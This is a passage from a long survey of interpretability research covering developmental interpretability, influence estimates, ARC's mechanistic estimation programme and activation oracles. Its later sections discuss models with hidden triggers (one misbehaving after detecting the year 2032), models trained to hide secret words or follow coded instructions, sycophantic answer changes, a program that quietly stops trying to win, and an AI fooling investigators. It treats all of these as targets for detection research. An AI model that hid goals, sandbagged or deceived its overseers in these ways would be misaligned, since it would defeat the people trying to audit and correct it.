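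A network's training recipe can still explain facts that would be hard to get from its weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) notes that image networks usually develop edge detectors in their first layer, while the first stages of primate vision respond to light or dark spots and edge detectors become dominant only later. When researchers restricted a network's early connections, much as the optic nerve does in an animal, the network developed spot detectors in its early layers and edge detectors in later ones. The difference in architecture may therefore explain why the usual networks differ from the animal.

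Lindsay suspects that trained networks also have shorter descriptions that nobody has found yet. In one study, researchers could predict as many as 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. She also asks whether an explanation has to include the whole dataset, or whether a summary of its statistics would be enough.

### Features that may be leftovers

The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra gives a different reason for studying training. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, she argues that people who look only at a finished network can mistake its leftovers for working parts. The human tailbone makes sense only to someone who knows that our ancestors had tails. Similarly, language models first learn which words often occur together and later learn more complex patterns, so a structure from the early phase could survive after the network stops using it. Other structures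 may be side effects of training that never had a use.

Saphra gives an example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Some units in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such units from developing during training, performance improved. This shows that a network can do the task without these units, even though they seem necessary. But a network trained without this intervention may still depend on the ones it has.

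Saphra warns that switching the units off in the finished network can be misleading. If a unit interacts strongly with the rest of the network, switching it off may ruin the network's French even if the unit has no particular role in French. Timing can provide further evidence, because a structure and the ability it supports should appear at about the same time during training. In one model that fills in missing words, an internal structure developed, and immediately afterwards the model got much better at some difficult points of grammar.

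Saphra accepts that causal claims still require interventions. She proposes only that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

### Dividing training into stages

Developmental interpretability turns this idea into a method:

1. Save checkpoints throughout training.
2. At each checkpoint, estimate how freely the weights can move without making the network worse.
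3. Find the points where this estimate briefly levels off, and treat them as boundaries between stages.
4. Compare the network's behaviour and internal structure before and after each boundary to find out what changed.

The quantity in the second step is the local learning coefficient, written λ. It comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. Suppose a network has only two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², so moving either weight away from zero makes the network worse. The settings with a loss below a limit ε form a disc with an area of πε, so dividing ε by 100 also divides the area by 100.

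Now suppose the loss is (u + v)². Raising u does no harm if v falls by the same amount, so the good settings form a strip around a line. The width of the strip is proportional to √ε, and making the limit 100 times stricter leaves a tenth of the area. In general, apart from a slowly changing factor,

volume of good settings ∝ ε^λ

so λ is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A lower λ means that the data constrain the weights less, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

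Researchers can't measure this volume directly for a large network, so they randomly vary the weights near their trained values, favouring settings with low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate of λ.

### When more data changes the preferred solution

Singular learning theory predicts which solution a Bayesian learner will prefer. Such a learner does not choose one setting of the weights, but gives every setting a probability based on how well it fits the data. For a solution and the settings around it, the main terms of Watanabe's formula are

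F ≈ n × ℓ + λ × log n

F is the solution's free energy, n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the solution's average loss per example, λ is its local learning coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm. The learner favours the solution with the lowest F. The first term is smaller for more accurate solutions, and the second is smaller for simpler ones.

For example, suppose a simple solution captures only common patterns and has a loss of 0.5 and a λ of 10. A complex solution also captures the exceptions and has a loss of 0.4 and a λ of 60. If we ignore the smaller terms in the full formula, their free energies are:

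| Training examples | Simple solution | Complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 814 | Simple |
| 4,000 | 2,083 | 2,098 | Simple |
| 4,400 | 2,284 | 2,263 | Complex |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 4,553 | Complex |

The preference changes when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 50 / 0.1 = 500, which corresponds to about 4,170 examples. The change is abrupt because each unit of free energy changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. At 4,000 examples, the odds are more than two million to one in favor of the simple solution. At 4,400, they are about 800 million to one against it.

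*Patterning* (2026) notes that when two solutions fit the data equally well, λ determines which is more likely. If their λ values differ by 2, then with 1,000 examples the simpler solution is 1,000², or one million, times as likely.

The formula resembles the sum of explanation and corrections that Gauderis and colleagues minimise. The first term measures the solution's errors, and the second is roughly the length of the solution's description. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes this connection precise by proving that there is a way of encoding data for which the extra length depends on λ, given enough data.

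In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the formula to warn that even if the intended behaviour fits the training data best, a learner with limited data may end up with a simpler behaviour that fits slightly worse. A developer who wants a network to follow a long list of rules with many exceptions might therefore get one that has learned a shortcut.

However, the formula describes Bayesian learning, while developers train networks by repeatedly adjusting one set of weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report some evidence that the two processes behave alike. When other researchers trained transformers on a simple statistical task, the networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a higher-λ solution that memorised the training tasks. More training steps seemed to have the same effect as more data in the formula.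 But nobody has proved that ordinary training must follow the same path as Bayesian learning.

### Five stages of a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the method to a two-layer language model with about three million weights. Their estimates of λ divided its training into five stages:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
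|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and how to use a token's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look back at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

During the third and fourth stages, the model develops the mechanism that Ameisen and colleagues' graphs could not show in the "Aunt Sally" example. A first-layer head records at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, a second-layer head attends to the token that followed it earlier, "Sally", and copies it. The two heads began to exchange information during the second stage, before the mechanism was measurable in either their attention patterns or the model's outputs. Someone who studied only the finished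 model would see the mechanism but not the order in which its parts formed.

Estimating λ to find these boundaries required no knowledge of the mechanism, but the estimates did not show what had changed at each one. To identify the changes, Hoogland and colleagues used tests based on earlier studies of the same type of model, so they may have missed changes that nobody knew to look for. They found similar stages when they retrained with different random starting weights, but they don't claim that other models go through the same stages.

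They also trained a smaller transformer, with about 50,000 weights, to predict values from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, many weights in its final layers shrank to zero and the estimated λ fell. The standard theory describes moves towards solutions with a higher λ, so it does not yet fully explain stages in which λ falls.

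### Does the method work on larger models?

If λ showed when and where a mechanism was forming, developers could monitor a large model during training without first finding its circuits by hand. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested whether λ does this in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights and 154 public checkpoints. The task was closing nested brackets, which the finished model did correctly about 60% of the time.

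They first intervened on the outputs of the model's 144 attention heads and blocks of ordinary units, and found a circuit made up of 26 of these parts. When they removed the information about which brackets were still open, accuracy fell from 61% to 15%. Removing the same amount of random information left accuracy between 58% and 63%.

Then, at every checkpoint, they measured how strongly the model's predictions changed when they nudged the weights of one part, and compared this with the effect of removing the part. The two measures tended to rise and fall together from one checkpoint to the next, with a median correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they compared each part's sensitivity with the typical effect of removal across the whole model, so sensitivity was mostly a sign that the model was changing and did little to identify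 which part was responsible.

A different measure did better. The team slightly changed the strength of each part's output, and the effect on predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of removing that part. A high correlation is somewhat expected, because turning an output down is a mild form of removing it.

Ji and colleagues also found that, with standard settings, the random wandering usually used to estimate λ moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the solution that training found. Researchers had already applied the method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights without checking how far the weights could safely move.

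When Ji's team kept the weights close enough, estimates of λ at the final checkpoint ranked the parts in an order similar to the one found by removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the team had not identified the circuit. The method has not yet been shown to find mechanisms in a large model by itself.

### Tracing an output to its training examples

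Influence methods focus on the training data rather than the stages of training. They estimate how retraining the network without one example would change an output. They break the training data into parts, but not the network.

The classic approximation assumes that removing one example moves the weights only slightly. With a single weight w, it is

change in w ≈ slope of the example's loss / (n × curvature of the average loss)

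The slope measures how strongly the example pulled on the weight, and the curvature measures how firmly the other examples hold it in place. Suppose a model with one weight learns the average of ten numbers, which is 10, and its loss for each number is half the squared error. For the number 20, the slope is 10 − 20 = −10. The curvature is 1 and there are ten examples, so the formula predicts that removing 20 will lower the weight by 1. The other nine numbers average about 8.89, so the weight actually falls by about 1.11. The prediction becomes more accurate as the number of examples grows.

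In a real network, the curvature becomes a table with an entry for every pair of weights, so a billion weights give 10¹⁸ entries. Some directions also have no curvature, like the line along which u and v cancel out, and there the formula would divide by zero.

A newer relative of the method avoids the table by using random wandering, as the estimates of λ do. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, sample many slightly different versions of a network and calculate

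susceptibility = −Cov(behaviour, loss on the example − average loss)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. If versions that do better on the example also show more of some behaviour, the susceptibility is positive, and giving the example more weight in training should increase that behaviour. Like the classic formula, this only estimates the effect of small changes.

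Wang and colleagues tested such estimates on a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Theirs had nine billion weights and favoured long, heavily formatted answers. It scored the better of two answers higher 87.6% of the time when that answer also had the more elaborate style, but only 42.4% of the time when the worse answer did. The researchers estimated how emphasising each pair of answers in the training data would affect these two percentages. They used the estimates to adjust how much each pair counted, then trained the model again.

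As intended, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones, on average over five training runs. The estimates also helped explain a side effect, a large drop in the new model's performance on one group of safety questions. The weights linked this drop to a small class of training pairs, and a further experiment with those pairs confirmed that they were largely responsible.

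This is good evidence that the estimates are right on the whole, but weaker evidence about any single example. Errors in thousands of estimates can cancel out, and the experiment did not remove examples one at a time. That would be difficult to test because accuracy on the hard comparisons varied between runs on the original data, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and one example would probably have a much smaller effect. Researchers would have to average over many runs to see it. They also need to check the random wandering here, given how far it moved the weights in Pythia-1B.

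Susceptibilities may also help with Lindsay's question about summarising the data. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how the attention heads of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, would respond to extra weight on each of 780,000 tokens in context. Tokens that produced similar responses formed 510 groups that people could interpret, such as exponents in formulas or words that begin a sentence. Half of the groups matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a somewhat larger model, and the groups persisted in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A list of 510 patterns is much easier to read than a dataset, but it doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the network.

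### One recipe, many networks

The random numbers used in training can matter as much as the data. Suppose someone trains the two-unit network for absolute values on positive numbers only. The second unit, h₂ = max(0, −x), is 0 for every positive number, so no example ever changes the weight on its output. The finished network fits the training data perfectly whatever that weight is, but for an input of −3 it returns 3 if the weight started at 1 and −3 if it started at −1.

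An influence method would correctly show that removing any one example doesn't change the answer for −3. Both networks also have the same recipe, so only the random starting weight explains the answer.

Larger networks have the same problem, which researchers call underspecification. Many solutions fit the training data about equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Saphra and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random numbers, and found that the classifiers fell into distinct clusters that handled new kinds of input differently. To rule out that one cluster was simply at an earlier stage of learning, they examined checkpoints saved during training. Models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to a better cluster. The history of a particular run could therefore help explain how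 its classifier behaved, but the training recipe could not, because all the runs shared it.

Wang and colleagues' reward models also varied between runs. Across five runs, the standard deviation of accuracy on the easy comparisons was 0.3 points with the original data and 3.0 points with the reweighted data. The change in training data explains why the models became less biased on average, but not why some changed more than others.

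A training recipe is better at explaining what the networks trained with it have in common. Hoogland and colleagues' language models went through similar stages from different starting points, and the hundred ResNet-18 networks that Rabiza describes developed similar shapes.

The training recipe is less informative when a model is trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the results of its own actions. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that such a model helps to produce its own training data. Two runs that begin almost identically can produce different training data, so explaining either model requires a record of its particular run.

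Researchers can test explanations by comparing training runs. Saphra argues that if a structure and a behaviour appear together across many runs, and other differences don't account for it, they are probably linked, and that this is stronger evidence than one finished model can give. If all the runs behave alike on an unusual input, the training recipe is probably enough to explain that behaviour, but if they differ, researchers have to examine the particular network. Companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and outsiders even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model, so an outside auditor usually can't tell whether the recipe is enough.

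## What use is an explanation that no person can read?

Influence estimates, circuits and directions are all explanations meant for a person to read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, has dropped that requirement. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes explanations in a formal language that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate a property of the network, such as how often it will produce a dangerous output, and a person sees only the estimate.

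Such an explanation is non-reductive in the sense that it doesn't simplify, because ARC wants it to capture everything the network has learned. It can still break the network into parts, and ARC's methods so far work through the network layer by layer. Suzuki and Wang's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of explanation, because it rules out exact explanations only if they have to be short.

### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

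ARC supported Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs but considers proofs unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* traces the problem to how hard it is to prove that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but people expect it because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than the others.

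A heuristic explanation uses the same kind of reasoning, treating quantities as independent until someone shows that they are connected. Suppose two units in a network are each active on half of all inputs. With no further information, the best guess is that both are active at once on a quarter of inputs, although we could prove only that the share lies between zero and a half. If we then learn that the second unit is active exactly when the first is not, the estimate drops to zero.

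Unlike the proof's conclusion, which would remain true whatever anyone discovered later, the heuristic estimate can change with each new argument. How much to trust the estimate therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for connections.

Mechanistic researchers already reason this way informally. When they find a unit that detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they assume without proof that no other unit cancels its effect, until someone finds one that does. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the small network that Gross and colleagues had studied. The explanation roughly followed their cubic proof but approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

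### Counting surprise in a small circuit

To search for heuristic explanations automatically, an algorithm needs a way to score them. ARC proposes surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the result given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), as in log-loss. The surprise of the explanation counts the facts it relies on that could have been otherwise. The other term measures how unlikely the result remains once those facts are known.

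ARC demonstrates this on a logical circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate returns TRUE if both its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. In the top half of the circuit, seven gates combine the eight inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one value remains. The bottom half reduces the same inputs to one value in the same way, and a final gate combines the two values. The gates look random, but the circuit returns TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

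With no explanation, each output could just as easily have been FALSE, so the result carries 256 bits of surprise.

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate returns TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The 256 outputs together carry 106.25 bits.

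The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each of the 15 places in the top half where a NOT gate could go has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one place has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven pairs, either both places have one or neither does. Checking this takes 15 bits, and it means that the two halves start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. The correlation persists where the next gates in the two halves are of different types and disappears where they are of the same type. The explanation still treats the types as random, so each of the three layers of gates halves the correlation on average, leaving −0.125. The final OR returns FALSE only if both halves are false, and the probability of that is now 0.25 × (1 − 0.125), or about 0.219. The outputs still carry about 91.17 bits.

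Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking the seven pairs takes seven bits. The two halves now have opposite values at every layer, including their outputs. One of those outputs must be TRUE, so the final OR always returns TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Bits spent on it | Bits left in the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
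| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The NOT gates reduce the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the final account depends on them. An algorithm that kept only facts that helped immediately could easily miss that account.

ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total surprise with how much selection went into producing the result. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and built the bottom half as its exact opposite, which fixed all 23 of these choices, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with a lower total. The best explanation here is also a proof, but that isn't always the case. The best available explanation of a function designed to scramble its inputs may be that its outputs look random.

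The sum resembles the one Gauderis and colleagues use, with the remaining surprise in place of their corrections. For a real network, ARC envisages a general-purpose explanation with adjustable numbers. A computer would tune these numbers during the network's training to minimise total surprise.

### Why compete with sampling?

In practice, ARC now mostly uses a simpler test, which is how accurate an estimate is for a given amount of computation. The baseline is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results.

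Sampling works well for common events but badly for rare ones. If a network produces a dangerous output once in a million runs, a million random runs have a 37% chance of missing it. Such an event can also become much more common when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Knowing a network's structure can make it easier to estimate the chance of a rare failure. In ARC's example, an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the chance of each condition separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. But if the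 same unusual inputs triggered all three conditions, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's own size, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling. If sampling uses N runs, the algorithm gets about as much computing time as those runs take, and must satisfy

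average squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks contain randomness that no argument can describe more briefly. It expects an algorithm that matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

The estimate also has to be mechanistic, meaning that the algorithm reasons from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this but gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the algorithm runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, and it can show that there must be a reason for the pattern, but it can't identify that reason. A mechanistic algorithm counts only the 100 cases it has checked, so if there are about a million possible inputs, its estimate rises to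 just 0.0001. It keeps estimating an average of 0 for the other inputs until the explanation gives a reason for the pattern.

The principle as first stated has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the right answer. ARC closes it by requiring accurate answers to questions about the network, chosen at random from a set that can be far too large to list in advance.

An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so a stronger version of the principle requires a second algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains. Like developmental interpretability, this approach uses the history of training as evidence about the trained network. If the second algorithm took as much computation as training, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

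### Estimates for networks with random weights

ARC began with mathematical problems with random ingredients. By the end of 2025, it had algorithms that match sampling on several of them, including estimating the chance that a random logical formula is true. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* later described the general methods.

The main result so far is for multilayer perceptrons with random weights, as they are before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of these networks without running them on any input.

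For example, suppose a single unit computes max(0, 3a + 4b), where a and b are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then 3a + 4b also follows a bell curve with a mean of 0, and its standard deviation is √(9 + 16) = 5. The unit replaces the negative half of this curve with zeros, so its average output is about 0.399 times the standard deviation, or 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

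In later layers the activations no longer follow exact bell curves, and units that share inputs are correlated. The algorithm therefore carries summary statistics of the activations, called cumulants, from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants describe how pairs of units vary together, and higher orders measure how the activations depart from bell curves. At each layer, the algorithm works out how the weights and the zeroing of negative values change the cumulants, ignoring orders above a chosen limit K. For wide networks, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units per layer. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the squared error by eight.

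In networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they did about 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a value in the last layer of a four-layer network would exceed 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. For events with about a one in 570,000 chance, their typical error was less than 30% of the true probability, whereas 5,695 random runs would miss such an event 99% of the time. Their method outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were almost 100 times rarer than that.

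The comparison counts arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling because nobody has optimised them for real hardware. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

Depth is a bigger problem. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest with AIcrowd to find better algorithms. Entrants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling entirely. The Phase 1 networks had 32 layers of 256 units, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, which closes on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower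 to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

One participant compiled the published entries in *A technique census of Phase 1*. In one team's measurements, the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46 times at 4 layers to 1.3 times at 32. The same team used a mechanistic estimate of activations partway through the network to correct the random errors of sampling, and reported a gain of about 2.4 times. The participant wrote the census with the help of a language model, and it is incomplete because the leading entrants had published nothing. The contest shows that sampling is hard to beat even on untrained networks, but it does not refute ARC's conjecture, since a better mechanistic algorithm may exist.

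### Trained networks are much harder

ARC compares explaining a random network to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The present method can't do this, because it relies on high-order cumulants being unimportant, and in a trained network a few of them may matter a great deal. An explanation of a trained network would have to specify which ones to track.

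ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how far there is to go. It is a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC spent longest on a group that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Weights | Length of list | Network's accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
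| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

When the input is two numbers, the network only has to pick the smaller one. The researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network's output follows a simple formula. They needed 14 bits to describe the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 bits to compare the influence of the two numbers in four of the regions, and about 22 bits to establish that the two influences are nearly equal in the remaining two. From this they calculated, in a handful of operations, an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, so ARC counts this as a full understanding.

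The same approach fails on deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially. In the network with 432 weights, the researchers found units that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one number in the list is left out. They used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time. But their readable account left 11 of the trained network's 16 units mostly unexplained. They also had not worked out how errors in their approximations add up, and they had no good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network.

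Paul Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, says the programme rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, thinks this is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have almost always eventually explained surprising results. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if gradient descent can train a network, it can also find the network's explanation. He thinks this is less likely than not.

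He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass its researchers. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He still considers the plan the most promising backup if more conventional safety methods stop working. The results so far are consistent with those odds.

### Who decides what to estimate?

An algorithm can estimate how often a network behaves in a certain way only if someone has defined that behavior. One reader argued in a comment on Christiano's statement that no fact inside a network determines whether it does what people want. Whether an employee has followed a manager's wishes depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and how the result affects others. A complete account of the computation would not show which of these matter.

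Christiano accepts that part of this problem is unsolved. ARC currently works on quantities with exact definitions and plans to move on to events that people can observe. For example, he would like to ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. This would let investigators detect a fault without describing it first. In the loan example, by contrast, an auditor who asked only about specific groups of applicants would have to think to ask about people with new credit files.

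The question about investigations would not expose an AI system that could deceive the investigators. Christiano hopes eventually to refer to the hidden causes of what people observe, such as a real diamond rather than a picture of one, but says he has no complete account of how to do so.

### What about facts a network has learned?

A language model that answers questions about balloons has learned that people make them from rubber or foil. An argument about the model's weights can't show that people really do this, so it can't establish by itself that the model's answer is correct.

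Surprise accounting can handle some of this. If a network has memorised unrelated facts, ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation, as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise. But estimating how often the network is right in practice also requires a description of the world. Wu and colleagues used inputs that followed a known formula in their experiments, and they list inputs from real data as an open problem.

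Christiano's answer is to separate "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery". A machine-learning system would learn hypotheses about the world from data, and the mechanistic analysis would then estimate how the network behaves if those hypotheses are right. This division is reasonable, but if the hypotheses leave out the circumstances in which a network becomes dangerous, even a perfect analysis of its weights could underestimate the risk. ARC has yet to demonstrate this separation, and Christiano includes it among the goals to which he gives a 10% chance.

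### Does this count as explaining?

Another commenter asked what ARC's explanation of a chess program would look like, and suspected that nobody could find the rules of chess in it. Christiano agreed that it would not explain the rules to a person. However, using it to predict how often the program beats another one should take less computation than playing the games, and it should also help people find positions in which the program plays badly. If the program sometimes stopped trying to win, this would not appear in words in the explanation, but the estimated chance of winning those games would fall.

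ARC has become cautious about the word "explanation". *AlgZoo* defines an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of how well a network performs, and notes that ARC now prefers "mechanistic estimate" to "heuristic explanation". It describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not" interpretability. Erasmus and colleagues could still call the formal object an explanation, but it isn't one on the pragmatic view.

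For safety, it matters more whether the person who receives the estimate has good grounds to believe it. ARC does not require the algorithm to verify its explanation, because some facts about a network have no short proof. For example, a training procedure might try many random networks and keep one whose average output is high by chance. An explanation could include this fact, but the algorithm would have to accept it without proof. ARC relies instead on showing that the whole method is accurate on average across training runs. People can test this for common events by comparing the estimates with samples. For events too rare to sample, where the method would be most useful, they would have to rely on mathematical guarantees, tests on networks with deliberately planted faults, or the assumption that accuracy on common events carries over to rare ones.

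## Can AI interpreters and dialogue make a complex explanation usable

People can use an explanation without reading all of it, which matters because nobody can read ARC's formal explanations, and even a graph with 55 nodes is a lot for one person to take in. A patient, for example, can ask a doctor about one line of a long medical report and ask about the rest later. Researchers have tried to give people similar access to neural networks. Some train one model to answer questions about another's activations. Others want models to teach their users in conversation, or to coin words for concepts people don't yet have.

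### Training a model to read activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024 to train a language model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). To make one, researchers give the model they want to study a prompt that fixes some fact about its behaviour, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and record its activations. Another language model writes a question about that fact, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the right answer. The researchers then train the interpreter to give this answer from the activations and the question, without the prompt.

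In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained interpreters, which they called activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks. In about 600,000 of their million examples, the oracle received activations from some of a text's tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. These examples are easy to produce because the text supplies the answer. The rest were questions like those in LatentQA and yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive.

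An oracle is a language model, so it normally takes only text. To insert activations, the researchers put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt for each activation vector they want it to read. After the oracle's second layer, they change its own activations at that placeholder:

new activations = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation vector, v is the activation vector from the model under study, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. If h is (0, 5) and v is (30, 40), v has a length of 50. The formula shrinks v to h's length of 5, which gives (3, 4), and adds the result to h to get (3, 9). This rescaling lets the same oracle read activations from different layers, or the difference between two sets of activations.

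An oracle reads a network without decomposing it, but still simplifies because each answer covers only what someone asked about. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a user can't see how the oracle reached its answer or trace a mechanism through it.

### Secrets with known answers

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. A version of Llama 3.3 followed hidden, coded instructions. The team also trained models on facts about a hundred invented people, then gave the oracles activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. The oracles had not been trained on activations from retrained models like these.

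| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| The hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Facts about invented people (open models) | About 14% | About 5% without oracle training |

A third secret was the gender a model assumed its user had. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than starting the user's next message with words like "The secret is" and letting the model finish it, a method that needs no activations.

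Oracles can miss much of what a model has learned. When asked directly, the retrained models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people, so they had learned the facts. But the oracles for the open models recovered only about one in seven of those facts, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%.

### Could the interpreter have guessed from the text?

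An interpreter is useful only if it provides information that people could not easily get some other way. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with factual questions from earlier tests, such as which currency a country uses. An interpreter trained with LatentQA's method answered 64% correctly from the activations of Llama 3. An ordinary copy of Llama 3, given the original text instead of the activations, also answered 64% correctly. With another model, Ministral, the ordinary copy answered 68% correctly and the interpreter 61%.

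They also trained a model to rebuild the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt text. This worked about as well as the interpreter on most tasks, so a correct answer in such tests doesn't show that the interpreter found anything in the activations beyond the original text.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes tests that cannot be solved from the text alone. One set used 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model wrote both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact. The words were the same, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same verdict both times for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never correctly identified the missing information. In another set of tests, 49.4% of its answers were vague or generic.

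They also asked oracles to detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user. The oracle scored 0.60, where 0.5 means guessing, and a linear probe scored 0.77. However, they tested the probe on its own training examples, which probably raised its score. The oracles were still sometimes informative. When the team asked them why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, about 5% of the answers were specific, correct and impossible for another model to work out from the preceding text.

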